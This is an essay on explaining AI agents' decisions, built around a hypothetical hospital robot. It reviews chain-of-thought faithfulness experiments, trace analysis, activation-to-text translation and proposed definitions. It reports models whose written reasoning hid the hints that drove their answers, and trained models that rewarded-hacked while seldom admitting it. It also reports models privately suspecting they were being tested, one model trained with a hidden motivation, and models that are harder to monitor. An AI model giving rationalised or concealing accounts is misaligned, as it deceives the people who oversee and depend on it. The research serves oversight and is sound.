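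Because a language model is a learned network, machine learning researchers can calculate attributions for the words it writes. It also writes plans, often as a list of steps, but no planner has checked them against a model of preconditions and effects. When asked for its reasons, it usually replies in terms of beliefs and goals, as a BDI agent would, but it has no stored beliefs that an engineer could look up.

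These agents now work on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, on a new and harder set of mostly software tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Failures are still common on much shorter tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Someone has to work out what went wrong in the other 65%, which may mean looking through hundreds of steps.

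Suppose a language model now controls the hospital robot and its choices still follow the formula from earlier. The model receives a 0.4 chance of a blockage and a low battery reading, sends the robot down the long corridor, and gives the nurse the low battery as the reason. She could accept this explanation or ask an engineer to check it against the execution trace or the activity inside the network.

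### The agent's own account

A language model can write out its reasoning before it acts (a chain of thought) or answer a question about the action afterwards. The later answer is a post hoc explanation, composed largely from the text of what has already happened. The chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because it is part of the input the model uses to generate what follows, so most experiments have tested it.

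*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The team gave two models multiple-choice questions, preceded by a few worked examples rearranged so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In another version, the user suggested an answer. Across 13 kinds of task, these biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations for answers that agreed with the bias. Only one mentioned the bias, and the others gave reasons related to the question. For example, without the biased examples, one model correctly explained that shooting from outside the eighteen-yard box is part of football. When given those examples, it wrote that the phrase was not common in the sport.

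Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested two models that had such training. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the team checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. After a correction for answers that would have changed by chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

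Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a wrong answer that matched a hint. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is closer to what worries people about agents, that a system has learned a shortcut and gives a respectable reason for what it does.

These experiments show that a chain of thought can omit something that changed the answer. They are less informative about how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose influences that a model could use without any reasoning, such as a hinted answer it could copy in one step. On a long task, a model that can't solve the problem without writing has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text is part of how it reaches the answer. This is a good reason to expect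 chains of thought to be more faithful on hard problems, but it depends on how much the model can do without writing.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Faithfulness rates measured on models from 2023 or 2025 therefore can't establish how far to trust a current model's written reasoning, though neither finding means that this reasoning is usually false.

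### A faithfulness test on the robot

An engineer can test the robot's account in much the same way, by changing one input at a time and rerunning the decision. The robot's stated reason is the low battery, so the engineer first changes only the battery reading, then restores it and changes the blockage estimate. The robot takes the long corridor when the score s = 5p − 1 − 0.5b is above zero.

| Run | p | b | Score s | Corridor |
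|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's inputs | 0.4 | 1 | +0.5 | Long |
| Battery set to full | 0.4 | 0 | +1.0 | Long |
| Blockage estimate lowered | 0.1 | 1 | −1.0 | Short |

With b set to 0, the robot still takes the long corridor, so a low battery wasn't necessary for that choice. With p set to 0.1, it takes the short corridor even though the battery is still low. The robot's report is therefore a rationalisation.

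The last run rules out the low battery as a sufficient reason for the robot's choice. Changing only the battery could not have shown this, because the robot might have had two reasons, each enough on its own, and removing one would not have altered its choice. If the low battery had been enough on its own, the robot would also have taken the long corridor at p = 0.1. The low battery actually counted against the long corridor, which is why the score rises when the battery is full.

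The hint experiments test only for omissions, by checking whether the model mentions a known cause. Testing the robot's report also requires checking whether the stated reason was a cause. The report "the short corridor might be blocked, and the battery is low" would pass the hint experiment but still mislead the nurse about the battery's role.

With a real language model, the engineer would need many runs, because the same input can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot took the long corridor in 90 runs out of 100 with today's inputs, in 93 with a full battery and in 12 with the lower estimate. Chance could easily explain the change of 3, but not the change of 78. A change to the input can also have side effects. Deleting the sentence about the battery might give the sentence next to it more influence on the model's choice, so it is better to replace "low" with "full".

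If an agent made 300 decisions in a task and gave two reasons for each, testing every reason 20 times would take 12,000 runs, each covering only one decision. To find out whether a reason affected the final result, the engineer would have to let the agent continue to the end of the task each time. For a long task, the engineer can in practice test only a few reasons and needs some way to choose them.

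### What the trace adds

The execution trace of a language-model agent normally contains the text the model received, what it wrote, the tools it used and what they returned. It is much like the episodic memory of earlier agents such as Debrief, and the surrounding program can record it without changing the model.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared explanations based on traces with feature attribution. They first tried attribution on a task that suits it, deciding whether a job advertisement was for IT work. They altered the advertisements slightly and measured whether the same words still ranked as the most important. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network. This test measures stability, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the maps produced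 by Guided Backpropagation changed very little, which was evidence that they didn't reflect what the network had learned.

To study agents, the team used 50 runs of an agent that handled airline customers' requests and 33 runs of another that looked things up on the web. A separate language model read each trace, without being told whether the run had succeeded, and marked whether the agent had committed each of six kinds of fault. The results for the airline agent follow.

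| Fault | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the current state | 53% | 19% |
| Strayed from the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Handled errors badly | 68% | 68% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

An agent loses track of the state when its notes no longer match what has happened. The hospital robot would do this if it found a bed in the short corridor at 9:00, received a message at 9:20 that a porter had moved it, and was still planning around the bed at 10:00. In the airline runs, this fault was 2.7 times as common in failures as in successes. The agent succeeded in 38% of runs with the fault and 74% of runs without it.

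The ratio of 2.7 is based on the airline agent losing track of the state in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. By an exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, and because six faults were compared, there is a fair chance that at least one would look this strong. The paper's summary of the same experiment instead lists 28 successes and 22 failures. If the summary is right and three of the runs counted as successes were failures, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.5. For the web agent the ratio was 0.9, but that agent succeeded only twice, so the figure means very little. Losing track of the state probably does harm airline agents, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to rely on.

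Chaduvula and colleagues' test of attribution on the airline agent leaves open whether attribution can diagnose failed runs. They reduced each run to its six yes-or-no marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and calculated Shapley values for that model. The values ranked the faults sensibly, with straying from the user's intent first and losing track of the state second. The values could not show where a particular run went wrong, because the marks don't record where in the run a fault occurred. The team did not calculate attributions for the agent's own network at the step where it made its mistake. They accept that such attributions could be informative if the explanation also covered the tools the agent could have chosen and the state it was in.

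The better argument for traces is that they record earlier events that an attribution leaves out, such as the bed in the corridor and the porter's message that should have lowered the robot's estimate.

Few people will read a trace that long, though, and asking a language model to summarise one doesn't work very well. Vineis and colleagues tried this and built an alternative. Their program first splits the user's goal into separate requirements. For the robot, one requirement might be to find out whether the short corridor is clear. At each step a language model proposes, for each requirement,

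- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled;
- whether the agent's own notes or requests contain evidence that settles it;
- whether anything returned by a tool or sensor does.

Ordinary code discards any proposal that doesn't point to a particular entry in the trace. It then labels the combination of behaviour, notes and sensor readings. If the robot acts as though it knows the corridor is blocked, but neither its notes nor its sensors support this, the label is "ungrounded". If a sensor has reported a clear corridor and the robot still acts as though it doesn't know, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then turns the resulting structured report into a short account for the user, without adding anything.

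The team ran the method on 548 traces from three agents that answered questions with tools, and a person built reference reports for 32 of these traces. When any discrepancy counted as an error, the program's reports recovered 82% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6% for reports by the same language model without the program's checks. Human raters judged 46% of the written accounts generated directly from a trace to be unfaithful to it, and none of those from the full method. The direct approach also failed to produce any account for 18% of the traces after 20 attempts, partly because some traces were too long for the service the team used.

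The difference is large, but the reference reports used the team's own format, which favours a program built around that format. Results also varied around the 82%, averaging 90% for one agent and 64% for another, whose published traces recorded mainly its reasoning and no explicit tool calls.

Vineis and colleagues also had a language model and people rate the direct accounts for overall quality. The model approved 83% of them, while people approved 22%. This gap is relevant to the airline study, which used a language model as its judge. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show that the airline study's judge was wrong. But Chaduvula and colleagues did not compare its scores with a person's, and they acknowledge that its judgements are partly subjective.

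In both studies, "faithful" or "grounded" means faithful to the trace. The robot's trace would contain the low battery reading, a sentence about saving the battery and the move into the long corridor. An explanation that the robot saw its battery was low and took the long corridor to save it would match the trace, but the reason would still be false. The method of Vineis and colleagues would find evidence for that reason, because it accepts an agent's own notes as one kind of support. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that reasoning in a trace is self-reported, and recommend comparing it with what the agent did. That comparison would not reveal the false reason, because the robot's words and action agree.

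The faithfulness test still depends on the trace, which holds the exact text the model received before it chose. An engineer can change "low" to "full" in that text and run the model from there. A trace that stored only actions and a summary of the reasoning would not allow this.

### Internal activity translated into text

Researchers can also look inside the network. As a language model processes each piece of text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the developers can't train a model on examples of good ones. Instead, one copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description, and another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover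 the activation from the description alone.

Let h be the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the round trip by

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over many activations and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The two copies start by learning from summaries of text, which typically brings them to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then train together to improve the score, and finish between 0.6 and 0.8.

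A high score means that the description contains much of the information in the activation. A description can score high without being true or even readable. In the team's experiments, the descriptions stayed readable and became more informative during training, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

They therefore tested some of the descriptions by intervening, as the engineer did with the robot. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested the model was already preparing to rhyme it with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited the related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".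 This is fairly good evidence that the description had picked up something the model used, although some of the altered lines made little sense.

The intervention matters because an activation can contain information that does not affect the decision. The robot's model had the low battery level in its input, so a description of its activations may well mention the battery even if the battery level did not affect the choice of corridor. Someone who had just heard the robot's own account might mistake that mention for confirmation.

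Anthropic has used the method mainly to look for things that models represent but do not write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and below 1% on conversations with real users. If those readings are right, the written reasoning left out something that could easily have affected the model's behaviour. No one can check the readings directly, because there is no independent record of what a model suspects. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to be more realistic, the signs became less common, as they should if the readings are broadly correct.

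In another experiment, researchers knew the correct answer because they had trained a model to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator tried to identify the motivation without access to the training data responsible for it. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other tools. The descriptions clearly helped, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

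The most serious limit is that the descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes include details that were never in the text, such as a line about a white jacket that one description quoted in the couplet example. Anyone can catch such an error by reading the original, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is nothing to compare it with. The researchers therefore look for themes instead of relying on single statements, give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words, and try to confirm their findings by other means.

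The verbaliser also requires a lot of computation, since it writes hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, and one activation per token of transcript, describing a 10,000-token transcript would produce 3 million tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to translate all of a long transcript this way.

By December 2026, Lindsey had reported that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable, but a complete account of its mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic was already building monitors on such tools and running them in its products, but Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against harmful behaviour. Other ways of reading the same activations could be used to check these translations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method that lists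 the concepts present at each layer, using estimates of how small changes at that layer affect later parts of the network. Their improved version identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they describe the work as preliminary.

An engineer who wanted to answer the nurse properly would probably first use the trace to find when the robot chose a corridor and what text was in its context at that moment. Descriptions of a few activations from around then might mention a blocked corridor several times and the battery only once. This would be inconclusive, but it would give the engineer a reason to change p as well as b before running the decision again, which the robot's own account would not.

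## The argument for a shared definition, and the objections to it

An engineer checking a language-model agent may use attributions, a trace and questions about beliefs on the same system. This overlap makes a shared definition of explainable agency look more useful than it did in 2022, when the organisers of the AAAI workshop called for one. They argued for it in a few sentences, which can be spelled out in four steps.

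1. Machine learning, planning and agent research study the same thing when they study how agents explain themselves.
2. Without a common definition, researchers can't compare results from different subfields or reuse them.
3. As a result, methods and tests have developed unevenly.
4. A shared definition would help to correct this.

The organisers said that development was uneven and that they hoped a shared definition would help. They left the rest of the argument mostly implicit, but Baier and colleagues have since argued that the subfields share one general problem, and that dividing it has made it harder to transfer methods between them.

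### Whether the subfields study one thing

Baier and colleagues point out that a one-off decision is a sequential decision problem with a single step. One can also always imagine a larger task in which that decision is one action among many. For example, a program that labels one scan makes a one-off decision, but a doctor who consults it about a series of scans may want an explanation that covers the series. A definition written for agents would therefore include classifiers as a simple case.

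The workshop's call named machine learning first among the areas it wanted to bring together, but two of the workshop's four organisers seem to disagree. Tulli and Aha edited *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, which treats interpretable machine learning as a branch of XAI separate from explainable agency. If the two branches are separate, a shared definition of explainable agency would leave out most of what machine learning researchers have written about explanation.

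The book's contents suggest a solution to this problem. One chapter covers decision-tree policies for groups of agents that learn from rewards, and another covers producing interpretable chess tactics, so machine learning seems to fall within explainable agency when the learned model chooses actions. A SHAP explanation of the robot's choice of corridor would then be included, but one of a rejected loan would not. This scope is narrower than the organisers' call, but easier to defend.

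Even when the discussion is limited to agents, people may want different things explained. Baier and colleagues report that the groups at their 2024 seminar named three things to explain: the sequence of decisions, the algorithm that makes them, and the environment. For the hospital robot, these would be its choice of the long corridor, the way its program compares routes, and its assumption that a blockage costs 5 minutes. Not every group wanted all three, and the cognitive scientists had little to say about the environment. Explaining one doesn't automatically explain the others, so "one phenomenon" is true only at a fairly general level.

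### Comparing and reusing results

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Position* that researchers seldom define what their explanations are for. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining an explanatory goal. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has developed methods before settling what those methods should achieve, and that this makes results hard to compare or build on.

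The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 12% error rate is large compared with the 11% of papers found to include a definition. But even if the model had missed a definition every time it was wrong, only 23% of the papers would have one, so it's probably still true that most don't. This finding applies only to machine learning, and it doesn't show that missing definitions keep the subfields apart.

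Researchers have reused methods from other subfields without agreeing on terms, though such reuse may be slow and lead to avoidable mistakes. Shapley values, causal graphs and contrastive questions have all been applied to agents that learn from rewards. SHAP scores for these agents were easy to misread until Beechey and colleagues stated exactly which quantity was being explained. One team could do this without anyone else's agreement, so a shared definition would have helped only if it had required such a statement.

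### Whether a missing definition made development uneven

The organisers blamed limited interaction, which is a separate problem from a missing definition, since people who share a definition may still never meet. The information that systems contain and the cost of testing also look like stronger causes of the uneven development.

The survey of machine learning papers supports this. Only 11% of the papers included a user study, although their authors published at the same few conferences, while 56% reported tests of faithfulness, which usually don't need participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are expensive and slow.

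They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had chosen an explanation method. About 53% mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation and 47% mentioned popularity, but only 29% mentioned rigorous research. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer. Still, a new definition wouldn't make methods easier to implement, so it might not change which ones people choose.

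Moshkovitz and colleagues would reply that definitions and tests depend on each other. If researchers don't say what an explanation is for, a reviewer has no grounds for rejecting whichever test was easiest to run. If researchers said that the hospital robot's explanations should let nurses predict tomorrow's route, a reviewer could ask them to test whether nurses can. In the practitioner survey, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, which fits this account. The lack of a definition could therefore have made testing worse without being the main reason it was uneven. Langley and colleagues' definition had been available for five years when the organisers complained, so having a definition was evidently not enough.

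### Different questions need different explanations

Explanatory pluralism is the view that there are several legitimate kinds of explanation, none of which can replace the rest. If it is right, a single definition might do harm by making one kind the standard for all.

*Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of explanation by what people want to change or achieve with them, and the hospital robot could need to give all four.

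| Kind | Question about the robot | What a test would check |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Which inputs led to the long corridor today? | Whether changing those inputs changes the route |
| Expectation | When does it generally go that way? | Whether the rule holds over many trips |
| Explication | What should it tell the nurse? | Whether the nurse understands |
| Role | Should a robot choose routes for medicines, and who supervises it? | Whether the arrangement meets the hospital's standards |

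An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The blockage estimate's Shapley value of +1.5 is a correct diagnosis, but it would mean little to most nurses. Yao does see connections between the kinds, including that an explanation that is easy to understand also needs an accurate diagnosis behind it. But improving the diagnosis doesn't by itself produce an explanation a nurse can use.

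The kind of pluralism determines how serious this is for a shared definition. *A pragmatist defense of non-relativistic explanatory pluralism in history and social science* (Van Bouwel and Weber, 2008) distinguishes pluralism about questions from pluralism about answers. Yao's table mostly concerns different questions, and a definition can allow for these by requiring researchers to say which question they are answering.

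A harder objection is that the same question can have several good answers. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) suggests that a good explanation fits the recipient's mental model, which varies with the person, their goal and the circumstances. It concludes that finding one is currently an ill-defined problem. The nurse and an engineer might both ask why the robot took the long corridor. The answer "There was a bed in the short one this morning" could satisfy the nurse but be useless to the engineer, who wants to know how the bed changed the estimate. A definition could still require both answers to be faithful, but it couldn't specify their content in advance.

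Pluralists have to explain why we call such different things explanations without pointing to a feature they all share, since a shared feature would seem to make them a single kind after all. Rice and Rohwer (2021), in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, try to solve this by treating explanation as a cluster concept. They list features such as citing causes, citing a law and showing what would have happened under different conditions. Several combinations of these features are enough to make something an explanation, but no single feature is necessary. One of their examples, that a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among five children because 5 doesn't divide 23, is an explanation that cites no cause.

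A cluster definition could loosely unite the subfields, but it would be less useful for comparing their results. If a system could qualify by having either features A and B or features C and D, two qualifying systems might have no shared feature on which to compare them. Researchers who want comparisons would have to choose at least one feature that every system must have, and faithfulness is the obvious candidate.

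### The danger of fixing a definition too early

A definition can also exclude good work that nobody has thought of yet. The 2017 proposal by Langley and colleagues requires an agent to report the alternatives it considered. If conference reviewers had strictly enforced that requirement, they might have turned away research on learned policies. That research led to reward decomposition, which gives the nurse a better answer than a list of options would.

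Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a similar objection, that deep learning succeeded by trying methods first and looking for theory later. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because their models' predictions improved on common benchmarks. Research on explanation has no equally clear signal, so more methods might only add to the confusion. They add that they don't want to stop work on new methods, and that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests, not theorems about existing methods.

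This is a good reply to anyone who thinks definitions can wait indefinitely. It is a weaker argument for one definition across all the subfields, because a team can state a clear goal for its own method without one, as Chakraborti and colleagues did for model reconciliation.

### Carnap's standard for a working definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought carefully about how to replace a vague concept with a more exact one, a process he called explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his four criteria:

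- similarity, meaning that the new concept keeps the intended uses of the old one;
- exactness, meaning that clear rules govern its use;
- fruitfulness, meaning that it helps people state general laws or connect their results to established theories;
- simplicity, which matters once a concept meets the other three.

All four are matters of degree, and a definition can give up some similarity to be more fruitful. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists found it more useful to define fish in a way that excludes whales.

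Carnap's work on confirmation is a helpful model because he showed that one word was being used for two concepts. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H in the absolute sense if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. It confirms H in the incremental sense if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without that evidence. Suppose the robot put the chance of a blocked corridor at 0.1 before it found the bed and at 0.4 afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5, the bed confirms the blockage incrementally but not absolutely. Confusing the two senses can lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

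The word "explanation" carries a similar risk. A researcher who calls an explanation "good" both when it is faithful and when it satisfies the listener could easily mistake high ratings from listeners for evidence of faithfulness.

By Carnap's criteria, "an agent that can explain itself" is simple and close to ordinary use, but not exact, since two researchers could examine the same robot and disagree about whether it qualifies. The definition of a complete explanation in model reconciliation is exact and has been fruitful in planning, but it requires a plan and a model of the listener, so it is not very similar to what machine learning researchers mean by an explanation. A working definition for all three subfields would have to be more exact than "an agent that can explain itself" and broader than the model reconciliation definition. It would also need to be fruitful, for instance by letting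 researchers state a result that holds for both a planner and a learned policy.

Carnap's approach makes an early definition less risky, because researchers need to replace a concept only where its vagueness gets in their way, and they can revise the replacement later. Several exact versions can also coexist for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one. This helps the organisers answer the pluralists, but it also weakens the organisers' case for a single definition, since two or three clearly labelled ones would meet the same standard.

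The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that the original problem often came from imprecise language. That answer is less convincing here because the nurse's question is clear enough. A definition built around whatever is easy to measure could be exact and have nothing to do with what she asked.

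### A shared taxonomy

Researchers could also cooperate without choosing a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism*, the philosopher John Dewey thought of the unity of science as coordinating many fields to work on practical problems. A taxonomy would be one way to coordinate, because it would show which kinds of explanation each subfield produces and where there are gaps.

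The 2024 seminar tried to draft a shared definition. Its reinforcement learning group arranged explanations by how many situations and how much time they cover. An answer to "Why the long corridor today?" covers one situation and one moment, whereas an account of the robot's whole delivery round covers a long period. The organisers then combined every group's answers into general statements. Baier and colleagues call the result a first sketch, and its breadth shows how hard it was to write a definition for everyone. The statement about decisions allows an explanation to address every aspect of a decision sequence, in the past, present or future, which all the groups could accept because it rules out almost nothing.

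In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues still list a unified taxonomy as a critical next step, so the sketch had not become one by then.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) offers a less ambitious option, a checklist that records which questions a system can answer, such as "why?" and "why not?", and what its developers have done to make the answers reliable. A developer could fill it in for a planner or a learned policy without defining explainable agency. However, the robot's false claim about its battery also answers a "why" question, so a long list of question types would not show that the robot explains itself well. The entry on reliability would matter more, but someone would need to have tested the answers.

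### Shared tests and the "xAI gym"

The shared tests that the seminar's evaluation group proposed would form a small software suite called the xAI gym. A researcher would choose

- a task, an agent and the event that needs explaining;
- the purpose of the explanation and the form it takes;
- the explanation method, data with known correct answers, and a way to evaluate the result.

For the hospital robot, the event might be the turn into the long corridor, the purpose might be to let a nurse predict tomorrow's route, and the form might be a single sentence. The gym would come with a few options for each part, and anyone could add more. Even three options for each of the eight parts would give 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, so researchers would still need to agree on which ones to run.

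The group worried that the gym would become a scoreboard. Its members thought this had happened in other areas of AI and might be hard to avoid. Their design would have charted each method's characteristics along several dimensions, which makes it harder to declare an overall winner but doesn't prevent it. The gym doesn't seem to have been released by December 2026, and Baier and colleagues don't mention it in their 2026 overview.

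Other teams have built or planned parts of something similar. In *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pocius, Neal and Fern released tasks designed for research on explanation. They thought the control decisions in the usual Atari games were too small and numerous to be worth explaining one by one. *XRL-Bench* (2024) offers a common evaluation for methods that show which parts of the current situation influenced an action, but not for methods such as video summaries. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025), Gyevnar and Towers propose comparing methods by what people do after an explanation instead of by how they rate it.

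The most detailed recent plan is EvalXRL, from Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. They will deliberately break an agent that learns from rewards, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high. A language-model coding agent will then try to repair it with the help of one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. If P stands for an agent's average performance, the score for the repair is

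(P after repair − P broken) / (P undamaged − P broken),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the undamaged hospital robot averages a reward of −3.5 per trip, and a fault lowers this to −6.0. If the coding agent gets it back to −4.0 with an explanation method, the score is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. If it reaches −4.5 without one, the score is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, so the method gets credit for 0.2. Another comparison gives the coding agent a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in making the repair.

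As of August 2026, this design had no results. Rachum and colleagues predict that no single ranking of methods will be possible, because different methods will help with different faults. If one method added 0.3 for faulty sensors and nothing for badly chosen rewards, and another did the reverse, both would average 0.15. They would tie on a scoreboard, although a developer with a faulty sensor should use the first. The researchers also expect some methods to do worse than no explanation, by drawing attention to something true but unrelated to the fault.

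Rachum and colleagues acknowledge limits to the plan. A written report may be useful to a language model and a picture useless, when the opposite would be true for a person. They therefore hope to compare the model's results with those of about 12 people who know software engineering. A method's score will also depend partly on how well someone has written its instructions. Repair is also only one use of an explanation. The nurse doesn't want to fix the robot, so a method could score highest in this test and still be useless to her.

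Rachum and colleagues observe that every way of testing explanations depends on an assumption about what understanding is. Researchers who use satisfaction ratings assume people understand an agent if they feel they do. Those who use prediction tests assume that understanding an agent means being able to predict it, and EvalXRL assumes that it means being able to repair it. Researchers who adopt a common test therefore also adopt part of a definition, even if they never write one down.

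## What a shared definition must settle

Since the 2017 proposal, researchers have published several more definitions of explainable agency and of explanation in general. These definitions differ on whether a trained network can qualify, and the hospital robot's false claim that it took the long corridor to save its battery would count as an explanation under some of them.

### Definitions published since 2017

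Langley (2019) gives the shortest definition in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*. A system has explainable agency if it "can provide, on request, the reasons for its activities". Baier and colleagues report that by the 2024 seminar, Langley had changed this to the reasons for the choices that led to the system's activities. The newer wording doesn't require a robot to give a reason for something it didn't choose, such as hitting a wall because its wheels slipped.

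Langley also named three kinds of self-explanation (structural, preference and process), which store different information about an agent's decisions. The summary of the talk doesn't define them, but the names suggest that the robot could report that it had to reach the ward before handing over the medicine (structural), that it preferred a cost of 3.5 to one of 4.0 (preference), and that it worked out both costs before choosing (process). An agent could give any of these explanations in a summary report or in answer to a specific question.

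Tulli and Aha's book, *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, keeps the three outputs of the 2017 proposal: records of decisions, summaries of behaviour and answers to questions about specific choices. The 2017 paper specified records of how the agent made and carried out its plan, but the book specifies records of the agent's "reasoning", so an agent without a plan could qualify. The book also describes studies with human participants as the best way to evaluate the explanations.

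Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define explainability as the user's ability to understand the agent's logic. They write L for the learning algorithm, R for its training records, F for the features in each record and T for the correct answers it learns to predict. An interpretation, I, is a function that returns a representation of the algorithm's logic, and the explanation is

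E = I(L(R × F, T)).

They describe E as the understanding a user gets from the interpretation, and expect E to differ between two users given the same interpretation. But the formula has no term for the user, so it can't produce that difference. It also assumes a system trained on correct answers, which a planner doesn't have. Their other terms are more useful. An interpretation is faithful to the extent that its logic is similar to the algorithm's, and explicit to the extent that the intended user understands it. If it is both, it is transparent.

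Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, use the same two words almost the other way round. In their account, an observer A interprets an object X by giving it a subjective meaning. The value I_A(X), from 0 to 1, measures how easily A can do this. To explain X is to produce another object X′ that A finds easier to interpret, so that I_A(X′) > I_A(X).

When X is a model M, the explanation is a simpler model M′, and it must meet two conditions. Its outputs must be close to those of M on a chosen set of inputs Z,

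Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ,

where Δf measures the difference and δ is a small threshold. It must also be clearer to the observer by more than some amount ε,

I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε,

where R and R′ are representations of the two models, such as a diagram or a list of rules.

Suppose a network controls the robot and the simpler model is the rule "take the long corridor when p is above 0.3". The rule always matches the network when the battery is low. When the battery is full, the network's threshold is 0.2, so the rule is wrong if p is between 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose this happens on 4 trips out of 100. If Δf is the share of trips on which the rule and the network disagree, then Δf = 0.04, and the rule is close enough for δ = 0.05 but not for δ = 0.01.

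The condition on clarity is harder to apply, because it requires knowing whether one object is easier to interpret than another by more than ε. Ciatto and colleagues accept that nobody can usually observe I_A, and reply that they only need to know which of the two objects is easier to interpret, but that comparison doesn't give the size of the difference.

*A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) points out these conflicts and proposes a third set of terms. In the paper's example, a rescue robot that tells its human partner to search the kitchen has disclosed a decision, which makes the robot interpretable. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it has also clarified the decision, which makes the robot understandable.

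| Work | What the system provides | What the listener gains |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Interpretation | Explanation |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Explanation | Interpretation |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Transparency, then explainability | Interpretability, then understandability |

In all three works, a system provides something and a listener gains something from it. The works differ mostly in what they call each part, which a shared vocabulary could fix.

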